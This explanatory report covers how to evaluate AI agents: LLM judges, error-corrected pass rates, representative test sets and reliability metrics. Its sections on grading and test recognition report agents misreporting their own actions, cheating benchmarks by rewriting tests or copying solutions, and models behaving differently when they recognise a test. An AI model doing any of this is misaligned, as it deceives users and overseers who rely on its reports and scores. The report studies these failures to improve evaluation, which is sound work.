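In a joint test published in June 2026, the Singaporean and Korean institutes scored correctness and safety separately. Three agents worked through 12 office and customer-service scenarios that involved handling sensitive data, and no user tried to trick them into an attack. An agent might have to write a welcome email from files that also contained passwords, or summarise a meeting for outsiders without revealing that the company was thinking of suing them. Each institute ran each agent ten times per scenario. No agent completed every scenario both correctly and safely.

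The results for the six scenarios that Singapore designed show how much the combined requirement matters. Each figure comes from 60 runs.

| Agent | Fully correct, Singapore's set-up | Fully safe, Singapore's set-up | Both, Singapore's set-up | Both, Korea's set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 38.3% | 51.7% | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Model B | 58.3% | 100% | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Model C | 50.0% | 55.0% | 23.3% | 26.7% |

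The institutes used the same scenarios, criteria and LLM judge but built their test software independently. Model B's result was 58.3% in one set-up and 35.0% in the other, so an outside team that rebuilds a test from a shared description may not reproduce the first team's score.

The transcripts also contain false statements by the agents. In one refund case, the agent recognised that it must not tell the customer about internal risk flags, then listed them in its message and reported that it hadn't revealed them. In another case, an agent clicked a "Pay" button, claimed to see a confirmation that never appeared, and added two flights to a real calendar. A grader that relied on the agent's own account would have passed both runs. The LLM judge caught some such errors, including an email that mentioned an attachment but had none. People reviewed a 10% sample of the runs to check whether the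 judge had applied the criteria correctly.

Safety scores also shouldn't credit an agent for avoiding a mistake it had no chance to make. An agent that never sends an email can't leak anything in one, so Baek and colleagues marked safety criteria "not applicable" in such cases and reported how often this happened. For Model C, 19.1% of safety criteria were not applicable on the Korean scenarios in Korea's set-up. For the insurance agent, "sent no patient data to the wrong clinic" should count as a success only if the agent wrote to a clinic.

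Reading the run can also show differences between agents with similar scores. Kirgis and colleagues looked at 13 τ-bench tasks in which the customer presses the agent to break the rules. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade.

Some of this work doesn't need a judge. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) had seven models improve programs and other technical work over two to 12 hours, while code scored each version. From those scores they calculated how reliably an agent turned changes into working versions, and how well it kept its gains and recovered from setbacks. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro finished with similar results, 0.663 and 0.652 out of 1. But GPT-5.5 was better at producing working versions (0.958 against 0.889), and Gemini was better at keeping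 gains and recovering (0.920 against 0.858), so the two models would need different improvements. The insurance company could similarly check the draft form after every edit to see whether the agent had entered a correct date and later overwritten it.

### Agents that cheat on the grader

An agent may also pass by exploiting the test. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive on a system where the agent could change files. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could replace the tests with ones that always pass and score 100% without doing any of the jobs. Kirgis and colleagues collected cases where agents did cheat, by rewriting the evaluation code, returning hard-coded answers, or finding the solution online.

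In several runs of METR's comparison, the agent found the human developers' solution on GitHub, where the projects keep their code. METR excluded those runs, checked the other runs on the same tasks by hand, and found a few more cases.

The best protection against cheating is to keep the tests and reference answers where the agent can't reach them, and to grade from records it can't edit. Somebody should also read the successful runs to check for cheating, since cheating in a failed run doesn't inflate the score.

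### Where the fault began

A failed verdict doesn't show what to repair. Wang, Wen and colleagues studied where errors start in 95 failed runs by teams of agents, most of them working on research questions. In 88 runs from one collection, the median fault entered 18% of the way through, and the median gap between the fault and the visible failure was 67% of the run. In the insurance agent's 60-action run, that would mean a mistake at about action 11 that becomes visible about 40 actions later.

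In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the transcript contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the run failed. In 60 of those 68, no agent acted on it. One agent assigned to check the others' work noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the results as verified. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully corrected the false belief. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the assumption that had caused the problem.

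The study covers only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents ignore contrary evidence in general. When an agent noticed the evidence and corrected itself, the run would often have succeeded and been left out of the sample.

The annotator was also a language model, Claude, and the study gives no figure for agreement between human annotators. The nearest check compares Claude's labels with existing human labels of the decisive mistake in the 88 runs. Claude chose the same step in 45% of the runs and was within one step in 59%. On the longer runs, it was within one step in 45%. Some disagreement is legitimate because Claude looked for the earliest fault, while the human labels mark the step whose correction would have saved the run. Even so, the 18% figure is less certain than it looks.

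The human labels were also incomplete. In 26 of 58 runs in one part of the collection, the model provider's content filter stopped the agent that coordinated the others. In 25 of these, the harness then produced a final answer that no agent had written. The human labelers blamed a different agent in 21 of those 25 runs. That agent may have made a real mistake earlier, but the label leaves out the crash. Wang, Wen and colleagues found the crashes with a simple text search, so this result doesn't depend on Claude's judgement.

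### Following a run of 13 million tokens

Nobody can read the longest transcripts in full. *Transect*, open-source software from the UK AI Security Institute, uses language models to produce an overview in which a person can check each label against the original. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, describe five stages:

1. The software numbers the main agent's outputs, so that all later information shares one timeline.
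2. The evaluator selects the task and the attempts to analyse.
3. Programs called scanners go through the transcript. Some extract recorded facts, such as the number of tokens in each step. Others ask an LLM judge to label what the agent was doing.
4. The software stores the results in tables.
5. It produces a report with links from each label to the part of the transcript behind it.

Before the analysis, the evaluator writes a file that gives the background to the task and defines every label, and reuses it for all runs of the same kind. For the insurance agent, the labels might include "checking the patient's history" and "asking the clinic for a missing fact".

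In the demonstration, an agent had to solve a machine-learning problem and write a paper about it. The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.7, launched helpers 79 times, and the run produced almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them in the helpers' work. About three quarters of the tokens went into writing and reviewing the manuscript. Of the main agent's 580 outputs, the judge labelled only two as forming a hypothesis. The agent may have had few ideas, or the judge may have missed ideas that came up during other work, because it could give each output only one main label.

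Comparing the papers' references didn't require a judge. In the agent's paper, 18 of the 46 references had no match in three publication databases, compared with four of the 69 in a human-written paper on the same question. A missing match doesn't prove that the agent invented a reference, but a reviewer can use it to decide which references to check.

Pilditch and colleagues warn that this kind of analysis can be hard to reproduce. The evaluator chooses the judge, the wording of the criteria, whether to label single actions or longer stretches, and the statistics. Three judges, three sets of criteria and two units of analysis give 18 ways to analyse the same runs. Each may be defensible, but an evaluator who tries several and reports the most interesting result can end up with a finding that nobody else will reproduce. The researchers call this the "garden of forking paths", a term from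 statistics. The insurance company can reduce the risk by fixing its choices before it looks at the results, keeping every prompt and verdict, and reporting whether another reasonable choice would have changed the conclusion.

### Agreement between judges is not correctness

In the demonstration, the judge labelled each output five times and gave 81.7% of outputs the same label every time. This measures how stable the labels are, not whether they are correct. The judge was also the same model as the agent, Claude Opus 4.7, so it may have shared some of the agent's misunderstandings.

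Different judges can make the same mistake too. Suppose an insurer requires 12 weeks on each of the two cheaper drugs, and three LLM judges all take this to mean 12 weeks in total. They will agree and pass the same bad forms. To find out whether a judge is right, the company has to compare its verdicts with a nurse's on runs that were not used to write the judge's instructions.

Disagreement is still a useful warning. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same agent and got scores from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. The benchmark's judge writes new criteria for each task on every run, so its standard may be stricter on some runs than on others. But variation in the agent's performance could also explain much of the spread. An agent with a 69% chance of success on each of the 95 tasks would produce a standard deviation of 4.7 points even with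 a perfect judge. Regrading one set of saved transcripts several times would show how much the judge contributes.

Experts also disagree, but there is little evidence of how often they do so on long runs. The three experts who reviewed the 496 runs resolved their disagreements before giving a final verdict, and Vaghasiya and colleagues don't report how many disagreements there were. Some of the 92 "wrong" verdicts may therefore be cases on which experts would differ. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* measures the reliability of its labels, but on a set that deliberately includes every run on which the language models disagreed, so its figures are for hard cases rather than typical ones.

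The insurance company can measure this for itself by having two nurses grade the same 100 runs separately. Suppose that each passes 86 and they give the same verdict on 90. Agreement of 90% sounds high, but two nurses who passed 86% of runs at random would agree about 76% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this:

kappa = (0.90 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 0.58

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The two nurses failed 19 runs between them, but they agreed on only nine of those. The company should find out why they disagreed on the other ten before it uses either nurse's verdicts to check an LLM judge. If the nurses interpreted a criterion differently, that criterion needs rewriting.

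### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's errors

Once the company has reliable expert verdicts, it can estimate how far the judge's mistakes distort the pass rate. To do this, it needs the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of good runs it passes, and its specificity, which is the share of bad runs it rejects. Suppose a nurse has graded a separate set of runs, and the judge passed 98 of the 100 good ones and rejected 30 of the 50 bad ones. Its sensitivity is 0.98 and its specificity is 0.60.

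The runs that the judge passes are a mixture of good runs and bad runs that it missed:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge passes 180 of 200 new runs, or 90%, the true rate is (0.90 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.50/0.58, or about 86%. In whole runs, the estimate looks like this:

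| | Judge passes | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good runs | 169 | 3 | 172 |
| Bad runs | 11 | 17 | 28 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

The judge grades 186 of the 200 runs correctly, or 93%. Its main weakness is that it passes 11 of the 28 bad runs. This is hard to see from overall accuracy because most runs are good, so a judge that passed every run would still be right 86% of the time.

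The correction also widens the margin of error. If the 200 runs are different orders with one trial each, sampling error alone gives the observed 90% a range of roughly 86% to 94%. After correction, and allowing for the small number of runs the nurse graded, the range is about 77% to 95%. The company's bar for release is 85%, so it can no longer be confident that the result clears the bar. The range gets wider as the judge's sensitivity and specificity come closer to adding up to 1, because a judge with a sum near 1 hardly distinguishes good runs from bad ones.

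Specificity is hard to estimate because bad runs are rare. At a failure rate of 14%, the nurse would have to grade about 360 random runs to find 50 bad ones. She could instead grade all 20 runs that the judge rejected and a random 60 of the 180 it passed. If she finds three good runs among the rejected ones and four bad runs among the 60, then an estimated 168 of the 180 passes were correct. Adding the three good runs that the judge rejected gives 171 good runs out of 200, or 85.5%.

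The formula also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate on new runs as on those the nurse graded. A new version of the agent may make fewer mistakes reading dates, which the judge usually catches, but invent more medical statements, which the judge often misses. If specificity fell from 0.60 to 0.40, an observed rate of 90% would mean a true rate of only 79%. So the nurse has to grade a fresh sample whenever the company changes the agent or the judge.

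## Choosing tasks that represent live use

Even if the graders judge every run correctly, the score covers only the orders in the test. To predict how the agent will do in live use, the company has to assume those orders resemble the ones clinics will send.

### From a test score to a live success rate

Suppose the insurance agent handles two types of case. A routine case is a first request for a drug. An appeal asks the insurer to reconsider a refusal, so the agent has to read the refusal letter and answer its reasons. The agent succeeds in 95% of routine cases and 60% of appeals, so its overall success rate depends on the mix:

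| Live cases | Calculation | Overall success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% routine, 10% appeals | 0.90 × 95% + 0.10 × 60% | 91.5% |
| 60% routine, 40% appeals | 0.60 × 95% + 0.40 × 60% | 81% |

The same agent meets the company's 85% bar with the first mix but not with the second. It falls below the bar once appeals make up more than about 29% of the work.

This calculation, called reweighting, lets the company test one mix of cases and predict the result for another. It works best when the test includes many cases of each type. If the test has 180 routine cases and 20 appeals, with one trial each, the 95% margin of error is about four points at the 90/10 mix but nine points at the 60/40 mix. With 100 cases of each type, the margins are about four and five points. Testing more appeals therefore makes the estimate only slightly less precise for the current mix, and much more precise if appeals become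 more common.

Reweighting assumes that the appeals in the test are like those in live use. If insurers start refusing requests for new reasons, the 60% may no longer be accurate. Reweighting also can't correct for a type of case that is missing from the test, because that type has no success rate to put into the calculation.

### How tests and live use come apart

Henry calls a mismatch between test inputs and live ones "distributional invalidity" and recommends sampling test inputs from real interactions. Henry's experiments didn't test this advice, because they used generated scheduling problems and standard programming exercises. Companies that make coding tools have more practical experience with the problem.

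Jain's *How we compare model quality in Cursor* explains why Cursor built its own test, CursorBench. Public coding benchmarks mostly consist of bug fixes and puzzles, such as finding the best move in a chess position, and their instructions are more detailed than a developer's usual request. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* describes a CursorBench task that consists of an error report and the word "fix". Tasks can also be too short. Anthropic recounts that the code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's one-shot coding tests missed the model's gains on longer work.

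Leaked answers are another problem. According to Jain, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified after finding that models could reproduce the reference solutions from memory. Cutting off internet access doesn't stop a model from using answers it learned in training. Private orders are safer, but an engineer could still leak one by copying it into the agent's instructions as an example.

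Some users may be missing from the test too. If only large clinics let the company reuse their files, it will have few of the scanned, handwritten notes that small clinics send.

People change what they ask agents to do. CursorBench 3.0 covered editing, restructuring and repairing code. By version 4.0, Cursor had added tasks such as planning, code review, advanced tool use and long investigations.

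### Building a test from past orders

The insurance company could build its test set like this:

1. It lists every order from the past three months, including those that the agent handed over or abandoned. It sorts them by type and by what a mistake would cost the patient.
2. It draws orders at random within each group, taking extra appeals and extra orders for urgent treatments. It records each group's share of live work so that it can reweight the results.
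3. It replaces names and numbers, and removes details that could identify a patient in combination, such as a rare disease and a small town. It moves all dates by the same number of days, including those in the policy rules and on the agent's clock, so that a 12-week treatment still lasts 12 weeks.
4. It restores the patient's file and the policy rules as they stood when the order arrived. Today's file might contain the insurer's decision, which would give away the answer.
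5. Two nurses independently write the correct form or handover, resolve any differences, and run the agreed solution through the graders.
6. Engineers use some of the orders to improve the agent. The company holds back the rest for release decisions, because repeated adjustments to the same orders can raise the score without improving the agent elsewhere.
7. It reviews the set every quarter and retires orders that no longer match current rules or whose answers have leaked.

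Cursor finds tasks and solutions together by using software to trace finished code back to the request that produced it. But if a developer threw away the agent's work, there may be no finished code to trace, so this method could miss some of the requests that agents handle worst. The insurance company avoids this by starting from all orders.

Retiring easy tasks can also distort a score. Terminal-Bench 4.0 dropped eight tasks, two of them because every latest-generation model solved them five times out of five. Dropping those two makes sense for a benchmark that compares models, since they no longer reveal differences. But if the insurance company has 100 test orders in the same proportions as its live orders, with an expected score of 91.5%, dropping 50 routine orders that the agent always gets right would lower the score to 83%, although the agent hasn't changed. Those orders should keep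 their weight in the overall estimate, even if the company reruns them less often.

### Why past failures can't give a success rate

Real failures make good regression tasks, but a test built only from them leaves out the work that the agent already does well.

Suppose the current version succeeds on 91.5% of live orders, and the company builds a test from the other 8.5%. A new version passes 60% of this test, but its overall success rate also depends on the orders that the current version gets right, which the test leaves out. If the new version succeeds on 99% of those orders, its overall rate is 95.7%. If it succeeds on only 90% of them, its overall rate is 87.5%, which is worse than the current version's.

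Part of that 60% may be luck. An order that the old version fails one time in ten can enter the set after a single bad run, and the old version would probably pass it on a second try. The company should rerun the old version on the same orders before concluding that the new one is better.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report on an update to ChatGPT, includes tests built around cases that earlier models handled badly. OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests don't represent average traffic. In one test, simulated users drew the models into long conversations about self-harm. 9.9% of GPT-5.6 Sol's responses were unacceptable, compared with 3.3% of the previous model's. OpenAI saw no such increase in experiments with real users and is investigating the difference. The test may exaggerate a weakness that seldom matters, but a live experiment that is too small can miss a rare fault.

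### Replaying production conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested a more representative method at OpenAI:

1. They drew random user messages from recent conversations, kept everything up to that point and deleted what followed.
2. The new model wrote the next response.
3. An LLM judge checked the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. The rate of each kind served as a forecast.
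4. After the release, the same judge checked live responses so that the researchers could compare the forecast with what happened.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers looked at kinds of misbehaviour whose live rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Where they could compare the two methods, replaying predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, and tests built from past failures did so 54% of the time, only slightly better than chance.

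The forecasts of exact rates were less reliable. For GPT-5.4, replaying was more accurate than assuming no change for only 11 of the 20 kinds of behavior. The largest error was for cases where the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the live rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live system. They estimate that, without these differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

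The sample also left out business accounts, the developer interface, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data.

To measure how often a new version of a long-horizon agent completes a whole order, the insurance company has to restore the patient's file and run the new version from the original order. If the company instead replays the order from action 40, the new version continues from the old version's first 39 actions. The company can then check only how the new version acts from there, such as whether it invents a medical fact at that point.

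Williams and colleagues also tried replaying longer stretches of work, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. Another language model wrote the tools' responses, and a third tried to pick the real version of the work over a simulated one. The third model chose wrongly 11.6% of the time at first. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulator could use the original run, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network access.

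OpenAI has since used a simulation of this kind before a release. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which the new model received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The tasks were employees' own, so the ratio may differ for customers.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts came from live use or from an evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of live conversations as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of traditional tests. Many of the tests were identifiable from exam-style questions or requests for a file called "solution.py". GPT-5.2 labelled replayed conversations as evaluations about as often as live ones.

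*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on a similar task with 746 transcripts. It scored how well each model ranked tests above live conversations, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model did best within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. A 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, which the paper cites, found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent transcripts.

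A model can seem better or worse at spotting tests depending on which model wrote the live conversations in the sample. Li and colleagues found that every model they checked rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like live use.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute tried to find out whether the task or the environment reveals to a model that it is being tested. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, they reran real tasks from the institute's own use of Claude Code in an imitation of that product. When models saw a real session beside a rerun, the best model identified the rerun only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But models still recognised scenarios designed to give them a chance to sabotage safety research. A realistic environment can't make an unusual request look ordinary, although a model might find the same request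 suspicious in live use too.

Several experiments suggest that some models act differently when they recognise a test, though recognition alone doesn't prove that a model does so. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a model whose covert behaviour increased after its reasoning about being tested was removed. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes a similar result from Anthropic, in which suppressing that model's internal signs of test recognition modestly increased some forms of misaligned behaviour. When Anthropic assessed the later Claude Sonnet 5, it found that the model could largely tell tests from real use, with "only modest behavioral effects" so far.

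How a model classifies a test may also affect its behavior. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, examined how Qwen3-32B responded to risky requests. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated the request as a test of its ability than when it treated the request as a test of its limits. This is a correlation, so the wording of the request could explain part of the gap.

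These experiments concern safety and don't show how much recognising a test changes an agent's success rate on ordinary work. Still, the insurance company has good reason to remove obvious clues, such as a patient called "Test Patient" or a clinic that always replies within two seconds. It can mix test transcripts with live ones, ask a model to sort them, and read the reasons it gives. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes another check, which compares how often a model mentions being tested during safety tests and during live traffic. A low rate is reassuring but not conclusive, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

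### Evidence from live use

Offline tests let a company try a new version without affecting patients, but live evidence can reveal cases that the test set lacks. There are four common ways to collect it:

| Method | What it can estimate | How to repeat it | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel run: the agent works on live orders, but its actions have no effect | How often it would prepare a correct form | Save each order and its starting data, then rerun them | No clinic answers the agent's questions, and no insurer decides on its form |
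| Limited release: a few clinics use the new version | Its success rate at those clinics | Choose clinics by the same rule and use new orders | Staff may send it only easy orders, and refusals arrive late |
| Randomised comparison: chance decides which version handles an order | The difference between the versions on those orders | Use the same assignment rule and measure of success on new orders | A short experiment misses late refusals, and the result may not hold for work that clinics delegate later |
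| Monitoring: the company tracks all live runs and grades a random sample | Trends in success, handovers and types of case | Apply the same sampling and grading rules every week | Users meet the faults first, and a trend may come from the orders rather than the agent |

A parallel run works well until the agent needs a reply. If it tries to ask the clinic for a missing date, the company has to hold back the message and continue the run with a simulated answer. A limited release avoids this problem and limits the harm a bad version can do. Several teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed release agents to their own employees first, but employees may give an agent different work than customers do.

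Delayed feedback can make early results look too good. Suppose the agent submits 200 requests, and insurers decide the 120 simplest within a week, approving 114 of them, or 95%. They take two months to decide the other 80 and approve 48, so the final approval rate is 162 out of 200, or 81%. The company should therefore wait equally long for every request before it calculates a rate, and report how many are still undecided. While it waits, a nurse can grade a random sample of the forms.

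Changes in what people delegate can reverse a comparison between two versions of an agent. Suppose half of the clinics get version A, which succeeds in 95% of routine cases and 60% of appeals, and the other half get version B, which succeeds in 97% and 70%. Staff with version B notice that it performs better and start sending it more appeals. Version A now gets 90% routine cases and 10% appeals, so its overall success rate is 91.5%. Version B gets 60% routine cases and 40% appeals, so its overall rate is 86.2%, which is lower than version A's even though version B does better on both types of case.

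The company can avoid this by assigning each order at random after the clinic has sent it, and by not telling staff which version they have. If it can only assign whole clinics, it should compare the two versions within each type of case or reweight both to the same mix of cases.

A randomised comparison can also show which part of an agent matters. In an experiment Jain describes, Cursor removed a tool that searches code by meaning and found that it mattered most for certain jobs, such as answering questions about large codebases. Cursor's live measurements also detect work that passes a grader but doesn't satisfy the developer. However, a randomised comparison may need days or weeks of traffic, as Anthropic notes, and user feedback is sparse and comes mostly from people with serious problems.

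### Keeping both frozen and fresh tasks

A frozen test set lets an outside team repeat an evaluation, but it gradually stops matching live use. Replacing it with a fresh set matches current work better, but the new score can't be compared directly with last year's.

Williams and colleagues tested how well they could forecast live misbehaviour rates by replaying WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. On average, these forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. WildChat still correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time. An old public set is therefore useful to outside teams that can't see private data, but it isn't a full substitute. The researchers also found that misbehaviour rates often varied more during one model's time in use than between that model and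 the next. This suggests that a sample can go out of date within months, although changes to the model's instructions may explain some of the variation.

Clear version numbers make a changing test easier to use. Terminal-Bench now gives each version three numbers. A change in the first number means teams have to rerun their agents, for example because a task or time limit changed. A change in the second means only the grader changed, so teams can regrade saved runs. A change in the third means existing scores are still valid.

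The insurance company could keep a frozen set of 100 orders for comparing versions over time, and draw a fresh sample each quarter for release decisions. Suppose its June version scored 91.5% on June's orders, and its October version scores 86% on October's. To find out why the score fell, the company runs the June version on October's orders too. If the June version scores 81% on them, the agent has improved and the work has become harder. The company has to run this comparison before the provider retires the June model.

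The company should also archive each quarterly sample, along with the usual test records and the mix of cases it used for weighting. An outside team could then check the June release decision against June's orders, even after the company has started testing on newer ones.

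## Reliability targets and rare severe failures

Even an accurately estimated success rate counts all failures alike. Before releasing the insurance agent, the company also needs to know whether the agent can detect when it is likely to be wrong and how much damage its mistakes do.

### Twelve measures of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton, borrows four requirements from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. An agent should behave the same way each time (consistency), cope with changed conditions (robustness), recognise when it is likely to fail (predictability) and do little harm when it does (safety). The researchers measure these with twelve metrics, scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is best.

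| Group | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | How similar the proportions of each type of action are between runs |
| Consistency | Order of actions | How few edits turn one run's list of actions into another's |
| Consistency | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the standard deviation of cost, time and similar measures divided by their mean |
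| Robustness | Faults, environment, prompts (three metrics) | Success rate under changed conditions divided by the normal success rate, with a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between the agent's stated confidence and its success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | How often the agent is more confident in a success than in a failure |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
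| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of violations (0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium, 1 for high) |

An agent that succeeds in 80% of its runs on a task has an outcome consistency of (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36 on that task. The score is 0 if the agent succeeds half the time and 1 if it always succeeds or always fails. Small samples make agents look more consistent than they are. With a true success rate of 80% and five runs, the formula gives 0.49 on average, so scores are comparable only between agents with the same number of runs per task.

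The predictability metrics also measure different things. Suppose the insurance agent is 90% confident about every order and succeeds on 80% of them. Its calibration is 0.90 and its Brier score is 0.83, both of which look good. But the company can't use the agent's confidence to choose which forms a nurse should check, because the agent is equally confident about all of them.

### What tests of 15 models found

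The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 GAIA questions and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, after leaving out 24 tasks in which earlier research had found errors. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature 0 if the model allowed it. In further runs, they rephrased the instructions in five ways, injected tool and login faults with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as date formats. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. An LLM judge checked whether the agents had broken any rules.

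Over 24 months of releases, success rates rose much faster than overall reliability, which is the average of the consistency, robustness and predictability scores. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The individual metrics varied more:

- Calibration and compliance improved clearly in recent models. Incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation.
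- Most models coped well with faults and changed formats, but many did worse when the instructions had the same meaning in different words.
- Outcome consistency stayed modest, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose similar actions in each run but take them in a different order.
- Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

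The most accurate agent on the study's public leaderboard, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, succeeds in 80% of tasks but has a discrimination score of only 0.54, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

In late November 2026, the newest models on the tracker were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, and it had no results for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. The 20-run test of business tasks by Li, Ko and colleagues suggests that consistency may have improved since. GPT-5.4 got the same result in all 20 runs on 34% of the tasks and GPT-6 Astra on 75%, although GPT-6 Astra's overall success rate was lower.

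The tracker also describes two corrections. The original formula for outcome consistency scored every task with mixed results as zero, so the older published scores, which ranged from 30% to 75%, aren't comparable with current ones. The researchers also discovered that agents could find GAIA's answers in an input file and on websites, and closed these loopholes.

The study is also limited to two benchmarks with one harness each, and its safety scores depend on an LLM judge. Running the models at temperature 0 may make them look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best success rates.

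### Whether better models will be enough

One objection is that reliability will improve without separate effort as models get better, because a model that never fails is also perfectly consistent. The researchers accept this for a perfect model but point out that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Until agents are perfect, two of them can succeed equally often and still differ in how easily a company can anticipate their failures, like Agents A and B in the earlier comparison.

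In *New Paper*, an essay on an earlier draft, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that high-stakes autonomous work would need a success rate of 99.9% to 99.999%. They expect each tenfold reduction in the failure rate to be about as hard as the previous one, so they don't think a steady upward trend will reach that level soon.

The objection is partly right, because some of the metrics rise with accuracy. An agent with the same success rate on every task has an outcome consistency of 0.36 if that rate is 80% and 0.81 if it is 95%. If the agent always gives that rate as its confidence, its Brier score also rises, from 0.84 to 0.95, even though it is no better at recognising its failures.

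The gap between gains in accuracy and gains in reliability also looks smaller in proportional terms. The least accurate agent on the tracker completes 16.7% of tasks and has a reliability of 0.69. The most reliable agent completes 74.6% and has a reliability of 0.87. From the first to the second, the failure rate falls by a factor of 3.3 and the shortfall in reliability by a factor of 2.4. Better models therefore help, but even the most reliable of these agents is far below 99.9%.

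### Why severe failures stay out of the average

The overall safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. Suppose the insurance agent sends a patient's file to the wrong clinic in 1% of runs, a violation with a severity of 1, and breaks no other rule. Its safety score is 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. If its consistency, robustness and predictability scores were all 0.85, including safety would raise the average to 0.885. The researchers therefore leave safety out of the average and treat it as a hard constraint.

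Even the separate safety score can hide the worst failures. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of runs, such as writing to the right clinic twice about the same gap, also scores 0.99. To decide whether to release the agent, the company has to count severe violations separately.

Counting rare severe failures takes a large sample. Running each of 26 τ-bench tasks five times gives 130 runs per agent. An agent that commits a severe violation in 1% of runs would have a 27% chance of committing none in 130 independent runs.

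### What a clean sample shows

If a fraction f of runs fail badly and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − f)^n. At a failure rate of 2%, a check of 20 runs contains no bad failures about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67).

The formula also gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean sample. For 20 clean runs at 95% confidence, the company solves (1 − f)²⁰ = 0.05 and gets f = 13.9%, so the runs rule out only failure rates above that. For larger samples, the limit is close to 3/n, where n is the number of runs.

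Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a study of self-driving cars for the research organisation RAND, use the same relationship to find the sample size. For a confidence level C, it is:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − f)

To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, the company needs ln(0.05)/ln(0.999), or about 3,000 clean runs.

| Clean independent runs | Chance of missing a 2% failure rate | Rates ruled out at 95% confidence | Failures in 10,000 live orders at that limit |
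|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67% | Above 14% | 1,390 |
| 100 | 13% | Above 3% | 295 |
| 300 | 0.2% | Above 1% | 99 |
| 3,000 | Almost zero | Above 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | Almost zero | Above 0.01% | 1 |

The 95% means that an agent with a failure rate at the limit would produce a sample with no failures only 5% of the time, not that the agent has a 95% chance of being safe enough.

According to Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, if an observer knows only that a system has run for a period without failures, there is just a 50% chance that the next period of the same length will also be free of them. If the company handles 3,000 orders a month, then 3,000 test runs without a severe failure, with no other evidence, would leave a 50% chance of one in the first month.

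If one failure occurs in the sample, the company needs about 4,740 runs instead of 3,000 to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. It has to decide before the test whether to allow that failure.

### How related cases and new versions weaken the limit

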